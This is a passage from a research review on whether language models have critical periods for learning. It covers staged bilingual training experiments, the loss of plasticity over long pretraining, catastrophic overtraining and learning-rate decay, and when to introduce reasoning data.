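The team trained two kinds of small model from 2019. GPT-2 has 137 million parameters and predicts the next token. RoBERTa has 125 million and fills in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. The text came from film subtitles, books and Wikipedia, with 600 million tokens per language. In the main experiment, the team trained the models on German or Finnish first and English second.

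| Condition | First stage | Second stage | Epochs of first language | Epochs of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | English, 6 epochs | Other English text, 6 epochs | – | 12 |
| Interleaved | Both languages in alternation, 6 epochs | – | 6 | 6 |
| Sequential | First language, 6 epochs | English, 6 epochs | 6 | 6 |
| Sequential, then interleaved | First language, 6 epochs | Both in alternation, 6 epochs | 12 | 6 |
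| Sequential with a plasticity penalty | First language, 6 epochs | English, 6 epochs, with the penalty | 6 | 6 |

In the fourth condition, the second stage trains the model on both languages together. The monolingual model gets twice as much English text as the others, so its results indicate what a native speaker might achieve, but it is not a matched control.

The team measured the models' English by perplexity per character and with BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". They also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

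### Late English and forgotten first languages

The monolingual models ended up best in English. The sequential models were slightly better than the interleaved ones, and the difference was clearer for RoBERTa than for GPT-2.

A critical period might close only after longer training, so the team also trained models for 48 epochs per language. The sequential models started English after 28.8 billion tokens of German or Finnish, counting repeats, and ended up performing about as well as the interleaved models. The team ran each condition only once, but found no sign that a longer delay does more harm.

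To measure forgetting, the team trained models on English first. Once the English text stopped, the sequential models quickly lost almost everything they had learned of it, as measured by perplexity. Their GLUE scores fell less than their BLiMP scores, probably because fine-tuning for GLUE gives a model more English to learn from. Models that kept English in the second stage forgot none of it, and RoBERTa continued to improve. Longer training on the first language did not prevent forgetting either, since models trained on German or Finnish for 48 epochs still forgot much of it during the English stage.

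A sequential model finishes training on English alone and can overwrite its German, while an interleaved model has to remain good at both languages. Some of the sequential model's advantage in English may therefore come from losing German, which weakens the comparison between the two.

The joint second stage avoids this problem, since the model keeps both languages. It gave RoBERTa better English than either the sequential or the interleaved schedule, but it gave GPT-2 worse English than the sequential schedule. The RoBERTa result is the better evidence that a late start doesn't have to hurt, although those models were also trained for six extra epochs on the first language.

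A smaller GPT-2 experiment, with 100 million tokens per language, tried eleven first languages before English, including the programming language Java. English perplexity was generally slightly higher when the first language was less closely related to English, but BLiMP scores showed no such pattern. Java helped with English grammar more than most of the human languages did, which suggests that many of the BLiMP differences were noise.

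### Building a critical period with a penalty

The fifth condition uses elastic weight consolidation, a method for reducing catastrophic forgetting. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the first language. During the second stage, the model minimises

L = L₂ + λ × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here L₂ is the ordinary loss on the second language, θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ_i* is its value at the end of the first stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which Achille and colleagues tracked in their image networks. The team estimated it on text in the first language by sampling ten tokens from the model's own predictions at each position.

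The formula comes from treating what the model learned in the first stage as a prior belief about the weights. Near θ*, the first-language loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and the Fisher information approximates how steeply it rises in each direction. A full description of the bowl would also need a number for every pair of weights, about 19 quadrillion numbers for GPT-2, so the method keeps only one number per weight.

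A single weight is enough to show how the penalty works. Suppose its value is 0 after German, and the English loss is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. With the penalty, the total is lowest at

θ = 1 / (1 + λF)

If λF = 1, the weight stops halfway, and if λF = 9, it stops at 0.1. More training doesn't move it any further, whereas a low learning rate would only delay its arrival at 1. The models behaved similarly. With the penalty, English stopped improving early, and raising the number of epochs from 6 to 48 made little difference.

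The penalty produced both effects seen in people. English was much worse when learned second, and partly survived when learned first, because keeping the weights near their old values protects the first language and obstructs the second. The result shows that one loss of plasticity could explain both effects in people, but not that the brain works this way. The penalty also starts suddenly, after the first language is complete, whereas people's learning ability declines over years.

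The team set the penalty strength λ to 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa so that each model would end up about equally good at both languages. Keeping performance on the first language at a monolingual level raised the loss on the second by about 1.5, which multiplies perplexity per token by about 4.5.

A λ that suits one model may have almost no effect in another. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, used λ = 20 in a two-layer model with 7 million parameters. The penalty made the important weights move only about 6% less and barely changed the model's internal representations. They ran each condition once and did not vary when the second language began.

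### What the results say about people

Constantinescu and colleagues reject the strong form of the experiential account, in which any successful learner must develop a critical period. Their models learned English no worse when it was introduced later in training.

The results are much weaker evidence for an innate cause in people. They fit the view that critical periods require a biological timetable, but they also fit the view that learning closes the window in brains and not in these models. Constantinescu and colleagues argue that, without other evidence, we should expect people and language models to be typical learners and therefore to share most properties. That gives some reason to look for an extra mechanism in people, but it is a starting assumption, and the known differences between brains and transformers weaken it. The team thinks a mixture of innate and experiential causes is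 likely.

*Lost but not erased* argues nearly the opposite, that experience alone can produce critical-period effects. Its evidence comes from speech recognisers switched abruptly from one language to another. They lost the first language but relearned it to a set accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models never trained on it. This advantage depended mainly on the earliest layers.

The two sets of results are compatible because the speech study found traces of the first language, not difficulty learning the second. Its models learned the second language about as well as models trained only on that language. In the German-to-French case, French accuracy was 93.6% after the switch and 93.7% without any German, for the same total number of updates.

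### How robust is the result?

The learning rate fell during each stage, and the team reset it and the optimiser before introducing the second language. The most serious objection, which the team acknowledges, is that this reset may have restored plasticity artificially. When Hwang and colleagues kept the old schedule in models of similar size, the models performed worse on languages introduced late than with mixed training.

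Resetting the learning rate is still reasonable when testing whether learning itself closes the critical period. Without the reset, training on English would have started at a very low rate, and the schedule alone could have caused a failure to learn it. The reset also makes the comparison with interleaved training fairer, because the model then trains on English at both high and low rates in each case. But the experiment can't rule out that learning had partly closed the critical period and the high rate reopened it, as may have happened when Pawlak reset the rate after training on blurred images.

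A constant learning rate would avoid both problems. The speech recognisers in *Lost but not erased* had no decay phase, but they switched languages after at most 8,400 updates, before the learning rate was due to stop rising at 12,000. They therefore provide little evidence about a switch after long training at the full rate.

The models may also have had more capacity than they needed. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest this as a reason why earlier, much smaller networks showed entrenchment and theirs did not. GPT-2 had about nine tokens of unrepeated text per parameter across the two languages, and repeating that text for 48 epochs added nothing new to store. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model had nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter, so it has far less room to store one language without disturbing another.

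The grammar and understanding tests were in English, so the team could not check whether models learn German or Finnish grammar less well when they start late. The models also may not count as successful learners, since GPT-2 scored about 75% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50% and people agree with the answers 89% of the time. A defender of the experiential account could say that these models had not learned their first language well enough for the critical period to end. Repeating the experiment with one of today's much stronger models would answer that objection better than more runs of GPT-2.

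### Moving the switch in a speech model

Constantinescu and colleagues tested only two lengths for the first stage, in separate experiments, while Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) tested ten in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* Koga and colleagues used HuBERT, which learns from recordings without transcripts by predicting labels for hidden stretches of sound. The labels come from grouping similar sounds. In the recordings, parents talked to young children in English, Japanese or French, with 82 to 107 hours per language after the languages in each pair were matched.

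1. Train a model on the first language for 80,000 steps, using labels based on simple acoustic features.
2. Use that model to make better labels, then train a new model on the first language for 120,000 steps, saving copies at ten points from step 5,000 to the end.
3. Train each copy for another 120,000 steps on the second language alone or on both languages, with labels made from that copy's own representations.

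The test used pairs of short clips that differ in one speech sound, such as "dig" and "dog". The model was given a third clip from another speaker and passed if its representation of that clip was closer to that of the matching clip than to that of the other. All the tests were in English, and the results are averaged over two random seeds.

When English came second, training longer on the first language either improved English accuracy or left it unchanged. This was true whether the first language was Japanese or French, and whether or not it stayed in the training data. When English came first and was then dropped from training, the models that had trained on it longest lost the most English accuracy. Models that switched from English early improved at it while training on the other language. Both patterns are the opposite of those seen in people.

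However, a longer first stage also increases total training and produces better labels for the second language. A copy saved after 5,000 steps has learned little about speech, so its labels are probably poor. The forgetting result also needs careful interpretation, because Koga and colleagues measured the change in accuracy. A model that has barely learned English has little accuracy to lose, and a larger drop does not necessarily mean a lower final score.

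One result counts against a late start. No model that began with another language matched a model trained only on English for 120,000 steps, despite having the same number of English steps. Models that began with one language and then trained on both also fell short of models trained on both from the start. This shortfall resembles a primacy gap, but it shrank as the first stage grew longer, whereas a critical period should widen it. Koga and colleagues suspect the labelling method may partly explain the shortfall. Making the second-stage labels with a model trained on the second language would help test this.

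### Studies that change more than the timing

Some other bilingual experiments look similar but say less about timing. Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on about 100 million words of French, German, Russian or Japanese for 100 epochs, then on English together with the first language for another 100. Compared with models that skipped the first stage, they scored higher on BLiMP:

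| First language | Score with first stage | Gain from first stage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 58.0 | 5.3 |
| German | 61.1 | 5.2 |
| Russian | 52.8 | 0.7 |
| Japanese | 56.2 | 1.5 |

The models with a first stage had much more training overall, so their gains are evidence of transfer, not of the best time to introduce English. The scores are close to chance, and the Russian gain is smaller than the typical variation between random seeds (1.2 points). Still, a long first stage in another language did not stop the models from learning English, and the French and German gains suggest that a related first language can help.

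*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) came closer to giving the staged and comparison models the same amount of German. The staged model, with 86 million parameters, trained on English alone for eight epochs. German then made up 20% of the samples, and its share rose gradually. Over the whole run, 18.4% of the staged model's data was German, while the comparison model had 20% throughout. The staged model had lower perplexity (111 against 117) but slightly lower accuracy at predicting the next token (29.0% against 29.7%). These scores combine English and German, so they don't show how well either model did on German.

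Other designs keep the total training time fixed, so a later start leaves less time for the second language. In *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*, Issam, Winther and Frank (2026) introduced English at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of a 64,000-step run. They kept the learning rate fixed after a warmup so that models introduced to English later would not also train on it at a lower rate. But the models that started English at step 48,000 still trained on only a quarter as much of it as those that started at step 0.

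*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of schedule with 15 first languages. Models that started English later knew it less well, and interference from dissimilar first languages persisted. These models also saw less English, which could explain their lower proficiency without any loss of plasticity.

### What this means for starting with English

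The most useful finding for a high-resource-first schedule is that a language introduced late can do as well as an early one if it gets equal exposure and a fresh learning-rate schedule. But the first language needs to stay in the mixture. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) likewise reports this for models that began training on a second language halfway through. Loss on the first language rose sharply and stayed high if its data stopped, but loss on both languages kept falling if training continued on both.

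A model can stop producing a language before it has lost the underlying knowledge. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100. If French text returned by about step 100, the model recovered the language immediately, but after that it relearned French much less easily. A developer who notices the loss early can therefore repair it easily.

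Their experiments with an artificial grammar also show a drawback of resetting the learning rate. The time until the model stopped using the dropped rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, but the time until its internal representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². Tripling the rate therefore makes the model stop using the rules three times sooner, but makes the representations decay nine times sooner. If this carries over to full language models, a reset that helps the model learn a new language would also speed up the loss of any language left out of the second stage.

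Elastic weight consolidation could protect English without replaying it, but by restricting changes to the weights, it would make the scarce language harder to learn. Replay takes up training steps and, in GPT-2, somewhat reduces performance in the second language. But it leaves the weights free to change, and it completely preserved the first language in Constantinescu and colleagues' experiments.

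Constantinescu et al. and Koga et al. both used the same amount of data for each language. In real staged training, the first stage could contain thousands of times as much English as there is Gaelic. The longest first stage in these experiments was 48 passes over the same 600 million tokens, which is a poor substitute for trillions of tokens of new text.

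## Measurements along long training runs

The bilingual experiments used very little text compared with the trillions of tokens that current models are trained on. Evidence about longer training comes mostly from saved checkpoints. Researchers can test each checkpoint to see what the model had learned by then, which shows when learning happens. They can also train a copy of each checkpoint on something new to see how well it still learns. Only this second method can show whether the ability to learn declines.

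### Initial and "critical" phases

Pythia is a family of open models trained on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the family to find out how much chance affects training. There are now ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different initial weights and data orders. Each run has 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens and 154 checkpoints.

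With two exceptions, runs of the same size developed in much the same way. Until about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens), the models mostly guessed on multiple-choice tests. In the "initial" phase, from step 1,000 to step 10,000 (20 billion tokens), they quickly learned linguistic information. The team measured this by training simple classifiers to recover features such as parts of speech from a model's internal representations. The classifiers' scores had mostly levelled off by the end of this phase. In the "critical" phase, from step 10,000 to step 100,000, the representations changed more slowly and the models settled on their final answers.

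The team calls this phase "critical" because they consider it important for final performance, not because its effects are irreversible. The paper is inconsistent about how much the models learn during it. According to a heading, most of the improvement comes from the critical phase, but according to the text below, most learning happens between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Accuracy dropped during the critical phase at every model size except the largest. The team did not withhold any data in one phase and restore it later, so the runs can't show whether a model could have learned the same things afterwards.

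The best evidence that the middle of training matters comes from the two exceptions, both with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training, and they finished with poor scores. Van der Wal and colleagues had fitted a hidden Markov model, which divides a run into a few states, to statistics such as the average size of the weights. Long before their accuracy fell, the two failing runs entered the middle state too early and skipped the one that normally follows. This could be an early symptom of the failure rather than its cause. The team suggests that researchers may need to intervene in training to connect these states with what forms inside the network.

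The learning rate may partly explain why the representations settled down. They changed fastest around step 2,000, when the warmup ended, and then more and more slowly as the learning rate decayed.

Foroutan and colleagues' results give no sign that the initial phase is a window for learning languages. That phase ends around step 10,000 of a Pythia run, which is about 20 billion tokens and only 7% of the way through, so an English-first stage would usually outlast it. Their models trained on English alone for at least 25 billion tokens, and the languages added afterwards still reached about the same loss as in models that had them from the start. Their models were larger, however, so the 20-billion-token mark may not carry over exactly.

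### Do the phases depend on the order of the data?

Elgaar and Amiri kept the Pythia recipe and changed only the order of the training text. They sorted the samples by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs, and compared each order with a random one. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters in all four orders, and a 1-billion-parameter model only in the random and verb-variety orders. Every main run covered 300 billion tokens.

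In a single hidden Markov model fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs, all four orders produced the same sequence of five states but differed in how long the runs stayed in each. Sorting by word frequency lengthened one of the middle states, and the other two sorted orders lengthened a later one.

This is weaker evidence for a fixed developmental sequence than it may seem. The states summarise the weights rather than what the model has learned, and all the runs used the same architecture and learning-rate schedule. Those shared settings could produce similar weight statistics even in models that learned different things.

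The order did affect some final scores. The table shows accuracy after 300 billion tokens on two BLiMP grammar tests, where guessing gives 50%.

| Parameters | Questions about a missing object, verb-variety order | Questions about a missing object, random order | Superlative quantifiers ("at least", "at most"), word-frequency order | Superlative quantifiers, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6 | 42.4 | 35.5 | 61.9 |
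| 31 million | 74.2 | 55.5 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| 70 million | 77.5 | 63.9 | 43.8 | 75.5 |
| 160 million | 76.2 | 75.0 | 80.5 | 95.3 |
| 410 million | 82.2 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 85.6 |

Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because the orders differed on them, so the table overstates the typical effect. The gaps don't all favour the same order, and at 410 million parameters they are small and favour the order that does worse on average.

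The training orders looked similar up to 60 billion tokens. After that, the loss of small models trained in random order began to rise again, and a few directions came to dominate the output layer in models with up to 160 million parameters. The researchers link this to the layer being too small for the task. The sorted orders largely prevented it, but the difference between sorted and random orders had almost disappeared at 410 million parameters.

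When they reversed the verb order in a further test with a 31-million-parameter model, the model lost the late advantage in accuracy, so the direction of the sorting matters. It is still unclear whether verbs are the reason for the advantage, since sorting also changes the order of the domains.

### Which text moves a model towards its final weights?

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the kinds of text that matter most at each stage. They score a training update by how much closer it brings the weights to their final values:

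contribution = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_(t+1)‖²

Here θ_t is the weights before the update, θ_(t+1) the weights after it, and θ* the weights at the end of the run. The team divided each update among the examples in its batch and estimated the scores from checkpoints, without retraining. They covered 18 Pythia and PolyPythia runs, with models of up to 12 billion parameters.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, scientific and computing texts made up much of the lowest-scoring 5% during the first half of training. Later, their share of that group fell and literature's rose. Technical text also became more common among the highest scorers. This seems to support the common practice of adding more mathematics and code late in training.

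But training data can help cause a capability without moving the weights closer to their final values. Suppose a weight starts at 0, literature moves it to 2, and technical text then moves it back to 1, its final value. The first move scores 0, because the weight is as far from 1 afterwards as before. The second scores 1. Technical text gets all the credit, even if the model could not have learned from it without the literature.

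The scores also depend on which weights are used as the endpoint. When Nishida and colleagues used the weights at step 30,000 instead of those at step 143,000, the new scores had a correlation of −0.55 with the original ones. Training on a different mixture would change the final weights, and so the scores.

The team also estimated how much each example would reduce the loss on held-out text from a particular domain. This more direct measure did not consistently show the same shift. Early in training, science texts were strongly overrepresented among the examples that most helped with science. Training on a text can therefore improve a model's predictions early on while doing little to bring its weights closer to their final values.

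The pattern also varied with model size. In the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, technical text became more common, not less, among the low scorers towards the end. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same changes more slowly. They acknowledge that only an experiment that changes the mixture could show whether technical text works better late in training. Even if it does, the model may still be able to learn from that text at other times.

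### A Vietnamese test after every cycle

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues directly measured their models' ability to learn by training copies of the checkpoints on Vietnamese. The eight models have 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that stores a vector for each token. They trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, so a full cycle took 40 billion tokens. Training continued for up to 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens.

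The team tested each model after every cycle by training a copy of it and measuring the area under the copy's loss curve on Vietnamese. A smaller area means the copy learned faster.

The 5-million and 12-million-parameter models got worse at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model began to get worse only after the seventh. Larger models improved before they got worse, presumably because some of what they had learned from other languages helped with Vietnamese. In the 314-million-parameter model, the area shrank by more than 1.5% before it started to grow.

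For each language, the team reset the optimiser and warmed the learning rate up again to the same peak, then held it constant. The decline therefore can't be due to outdated gradient averages or a decayed learning rate. This distinguishes it from most of the damage in the blurred-image experiments, which Pawlak nearly repaired by resetting the rate.

Abrupt changes of language aren't necessary for the decline either, since the three smallest models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model did worse than at its first test. When the languages alternated, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

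Nobody yet knows what inside the network causes this. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units, and the share of attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) that focused on almost everything or almost nothing. None of these measures tracked the decline consistently across model sizes. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model declined the most without a similar rise in inactive units after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank for twelve cycles while learning slowed.

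### How the decline depends on size

To estimate when each model began to decline, the team added tests within each cycle and smoothed the results. They fitted the power law

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters outside the token table and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of parameters delays the decline by only about 77%. The table shows what the formula gives for several sizes. The last two rows go well beyond the data.

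| Parameters | Blocks before decline | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4.5 | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 83 million | 46 | 230 billion | 2,800 |
| 314 million | 138 | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Larger models can train on more text before they decline, but on less text per parameter. If developers kept a high, fixed ratio of tokens to parameters while building ever larger models, they would eventually train past the predicted point of decline.

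The fit is rough, since it rests on eight model sizes, two of which lie some distance from the line. The language that came just before the test also affected the result. Models learned Vietnamese better after English and worse after Japanese, and these differences often hid the smaller effect of long training. The team therefore based the fit only on tests that followed Chinese, German or Russian.

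A model can also remain useful for further training after the decline starts. Marco-MoE's developers started from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, from a family trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 40 times the amount at which the formula predicts a decline for a model of that size. The resulting models still improved substantially with more training, although the developers had also enlarged the network.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning, and sometimes outperformed models with weaker decay afterward despite starting out worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the commonly used weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so stronger weight decay might have delayed the decline.

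*FIRE* (2026) introduces a way to reinitialise weights that aims to restore plasticity without losing earlier learning. In its language-model test, models that had trained for longer in the first phase did worse in the second, though overfitting may account for some of this because the first phase ran past its best checkpoint. Even so, resetting all the weights to random values did no better than continuing from the old ones, because it also erased everything useful the model had learned. The new method remained effective even after 60,000 steps of earlier training.

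### Overtrained models

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where training a model on more text made it a worse starting point for fine-tuning, the opposite of what developers usually expect. They fine-tuned checkpoints from OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions, and chose the learning rate separately for each checkpoint.

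Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving up to 3 trillion training tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks. It performed about as well as a version trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline "catastrophic overtraining". They estimate that it starts at about 2.5 trillion tokens for OLMo-1B, and did not observe it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion.

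Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues regard this as a form of plasticity loss and note that their formula predicts a similar starting point for a 1-billion-parameter model. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies measure different things, since a model can forget more of what it knew without becoming slower to learn. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on the new task but also made it forget more of its old abilities.

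Springer and colleagues attribute overtraining to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining. They tested this by adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights. More pretraining at first improved the noisy model too, but eventually made it worse, as the extra sensitivity came to outweigh the benefits.

A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. As in Saxe and colleagues' equations, the network learns strong features first and weak ones later. In the ideal case, learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ², but also gives the noise another way to do harm. The net change in the loss of the noisy network is

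2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 15, but one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Longer training therefore helps until the network gets to features weaker than 2, and then starts to hurt.

### Is the learning rate responsible?

OLMo-1B's later checkpoints had trained on more tokens, but also came from a point in the run where the learning rate was lower. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues trained new models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. Longer pretraining still made these models more sensitive. Even with a well-chosen fine-tuning learning rate, the 30-million-parameter models eventually lost more of their general language ability in several tests, and they also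 got worse at two of the tasks they were fine-tuned on.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that learning-rate decay is the main cause. As in Kim and Lee's two-pathway networks, a high rate keeps training from settling in regions where the loss is sharply curved. A lower rate lets the weights move into sharper regions, where fine-tuning's large updates do more damage.

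Two of the models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run before the decay phase. Each model's sensitivity to noise stayed about the same while the rate was constant, then increased greatly as soon as the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. If the number of training tokens were the main cause, both models should have become steadily more sensitive throughout the constant phase.

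Rofin and colleagues say that they "technically cannot claim causality", since they did not train matching models with and without decay. Yano and colleagues did train such models, and those trained with decay ended up in regions two to three times as sharp as those trained without it. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the average score after fine-tuning was 0.7 points higher without decay than with the best decay schedule. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that controlling sharpness during pretraining reduces later forgetting.

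These results do not fully explain Springer and colleagues' findings on smaller models, which all finished training at a learning rate of zero. One possible explanation is that a longer run with gradual decay also has more steps at low rates, even if every run ends at the same rate. Fine-tuning checkpoints from a run of several trillion tokens with no learning-rate decay would test this. If the later checkpoints still did worse, the number of tokens would matter independently of the decay.

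Developers can already reduce the risk by fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models that fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, those trained at lower rates kept more of their earlier abilities. This conflicts with the advice to introduce a new language at a high rate, at least if the old data is no longer in the mixture. Training on the old and new data together in the second stage eases the conflict, because the model still trains on what it might otherwise forget.

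### An early window or a slow decline?

In the Vietnamese tests, most of the models first became better at learning a new language, then gradually became worse, with the decline beginning later in larger models. This looks much more like slow deterioration after very long training than like an early critical period, which would make the ability to learn drop soon after the first rapid progress and then level off.

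The two smallest models declined from the first cycle onwards, but this doesn't make them exceptions, because the end of the first cycle isn't early for models this small. A cycle of 40 billion tokens is already 8,000 tokens per parameter for the 5-million-parameter model, and more than 3,000 for the 12-million-parameter one.

The main experiment could have missed a window that closed during the first cycle. The runs with a constant mixture are more informative because the team tested those models after every 5 billion tokens. For hundreds of billions of tokens, the 27-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese at least as well as it had at its first test. But all the scores are relative to that test, so they don't show whether the model had already become worse at learning it than a new network by then.

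This slow decline also can't explain Harwani and Zheng's primacy gap. Their smallest text models had about 100 million parameters and trained on only 0.3 billion bytes, while under the power law, a model of that size would start to decline at around 270 billion tokens.

In a high-resource-first schedule, the length of the first stage relative to model size therefore seems to matter more than whether the model has passed an early phase. The risk is greatest for small models that train on trillions of tokens of English before seeing other languages. The size of that risk is uncertain because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their models on eight languages, and a model trained only on English may decline sooner or later than theirs did.

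## Experiments on when to introduce reasoning and safety data

As with data in scarce languages, developers hold back most worked examples of reasoning and most of the text that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They add these in post-training, which turns a finished text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and often continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If early training determines what a model can learn later, post-training may be too late to teach these skills and habits. Several teams have argued that it is too late, but in most of their experiments the model that gets the data early also gets far more of it.

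### Reasoning data before fine-tuning

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for introducing reasoning data before fine-tuning. At NVIDIA, they trained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One model saw only general web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the data, or about 200 billion tokens. One of these models drew its questions from a large, varied collection, another from a small, high-quality one, and the third from both. The table shows average scores before and after fine-tuning on the high-quality examples. The tests after fine-tuning are harder, so the two columns are not comparable.

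| Reasoning data in pretraining | Score after pretraining | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with fine-tuning doubled | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The gap remained after reinforcement learning. The model with both collections scored 56.7 and the one with neither scored 37.9. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the first model scored 45% and the second 12%.

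Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining, but they base this on a single attempt to catch up, in which they doubled the fine-tuning data. The high-quality answers average more than 10,000 tokens, so the usual 4.8 million come to roughly 50 billion tokens. Doubling gives about 100 billion, while the models with reasoning data in pretraining had about 250 billion in total. The high-quality collection also has only 1.2 million examples, so the longer run presumably repeated them.

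Even so, the doubled run came within 3.3 points of the weakest model with early reasoning data. About three quarters of that difference came from one coding test, and the doubled run was slightly ahead in science. It was still 17 points behind the best model, a large gap for somewhat more fine-tuning to close. A larger fine-tuning budget might close it, but nobody has shown this.

In some comparisons, the choice of fine-tuning data mattered at least as much as the advantage from seeing reasoning data in pretraining. The three models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 32 in mathematics after fine-tuning on the large, varied collection, while the model pretrained without it scored 43 after fine-tuning on the high-quality collection.

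The experiment also provides little evidence about the start of training, because the reasoning data appeared throughout pretraining. Putting the same 200 billion tokens in the last fifth of pretraining would show whether the model needed them early or just needed a lot of them.

### Moving the start of midtraining

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, varied when code was introduced during training. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text, and began adding code after 12 billion to 105 billion tokens. From then on, code made up 10% to 80% of the mixture. They then fine-tuned each model on Python and measured its loss.

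An early start with 80% code gave the best result. When code entered at 105 billion tokens, 80% was much worse than 10%. Raising the share of code did not make up for a later start either, as performance got worse down the rows of this table:

| Code enters after | Share of code | Code tokens seen | Code tokens, weighted by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
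| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The models that started later saw more code and still did worse, so a shortage of code can't be the reason. Liu and colleagues suggest a "plasticity window" that closes during pretraining. But they used a cosine schedule, so the lower learning rate late in training could also have contributed. The last column weights each token by its learning rate as a fraction of the peak, assuming that the rate falls to zero. By this measure, the later models had less effective training on code. The team did not try a constant learning rate or a learning-rate reset.

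The low learning rate does not easily explain why 80% code was worse than 10% when both started equally late, since the 80% model was trained on eight times as much code at the same learning rates. Perhaps the abrupt change in the data mixture did damage that the few small updates left in training couldn't repair.

Introducing code late still gave much of the benefit of introducing it early. In one comparison, some models trained on data that was 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, while others trained only on code from 83 billion. The 160-million-parameter model's Python loss was 2.134 with the early start, 2.219 with the late start and 2.314 with no code before fine-tuning, so the late start gave about half of the early start's improvement. In the 70-million-parameter model, it gave about four fifths. The late runs had roughly twice as much code, but they also dropped the web text,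 which may have worsened their results.

### The same data at different times

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, varied when models saw special data but kept the amount fixed. They pretrained small models, mainly with 135 million parameters, on about 10 billion tokens of web text. Each model also saw a collection of text about music once. The team mixed some, all or none of this collection into pretraining and used the rest in a separate stage afterwards. They then fine-tuned every model on chemistry.

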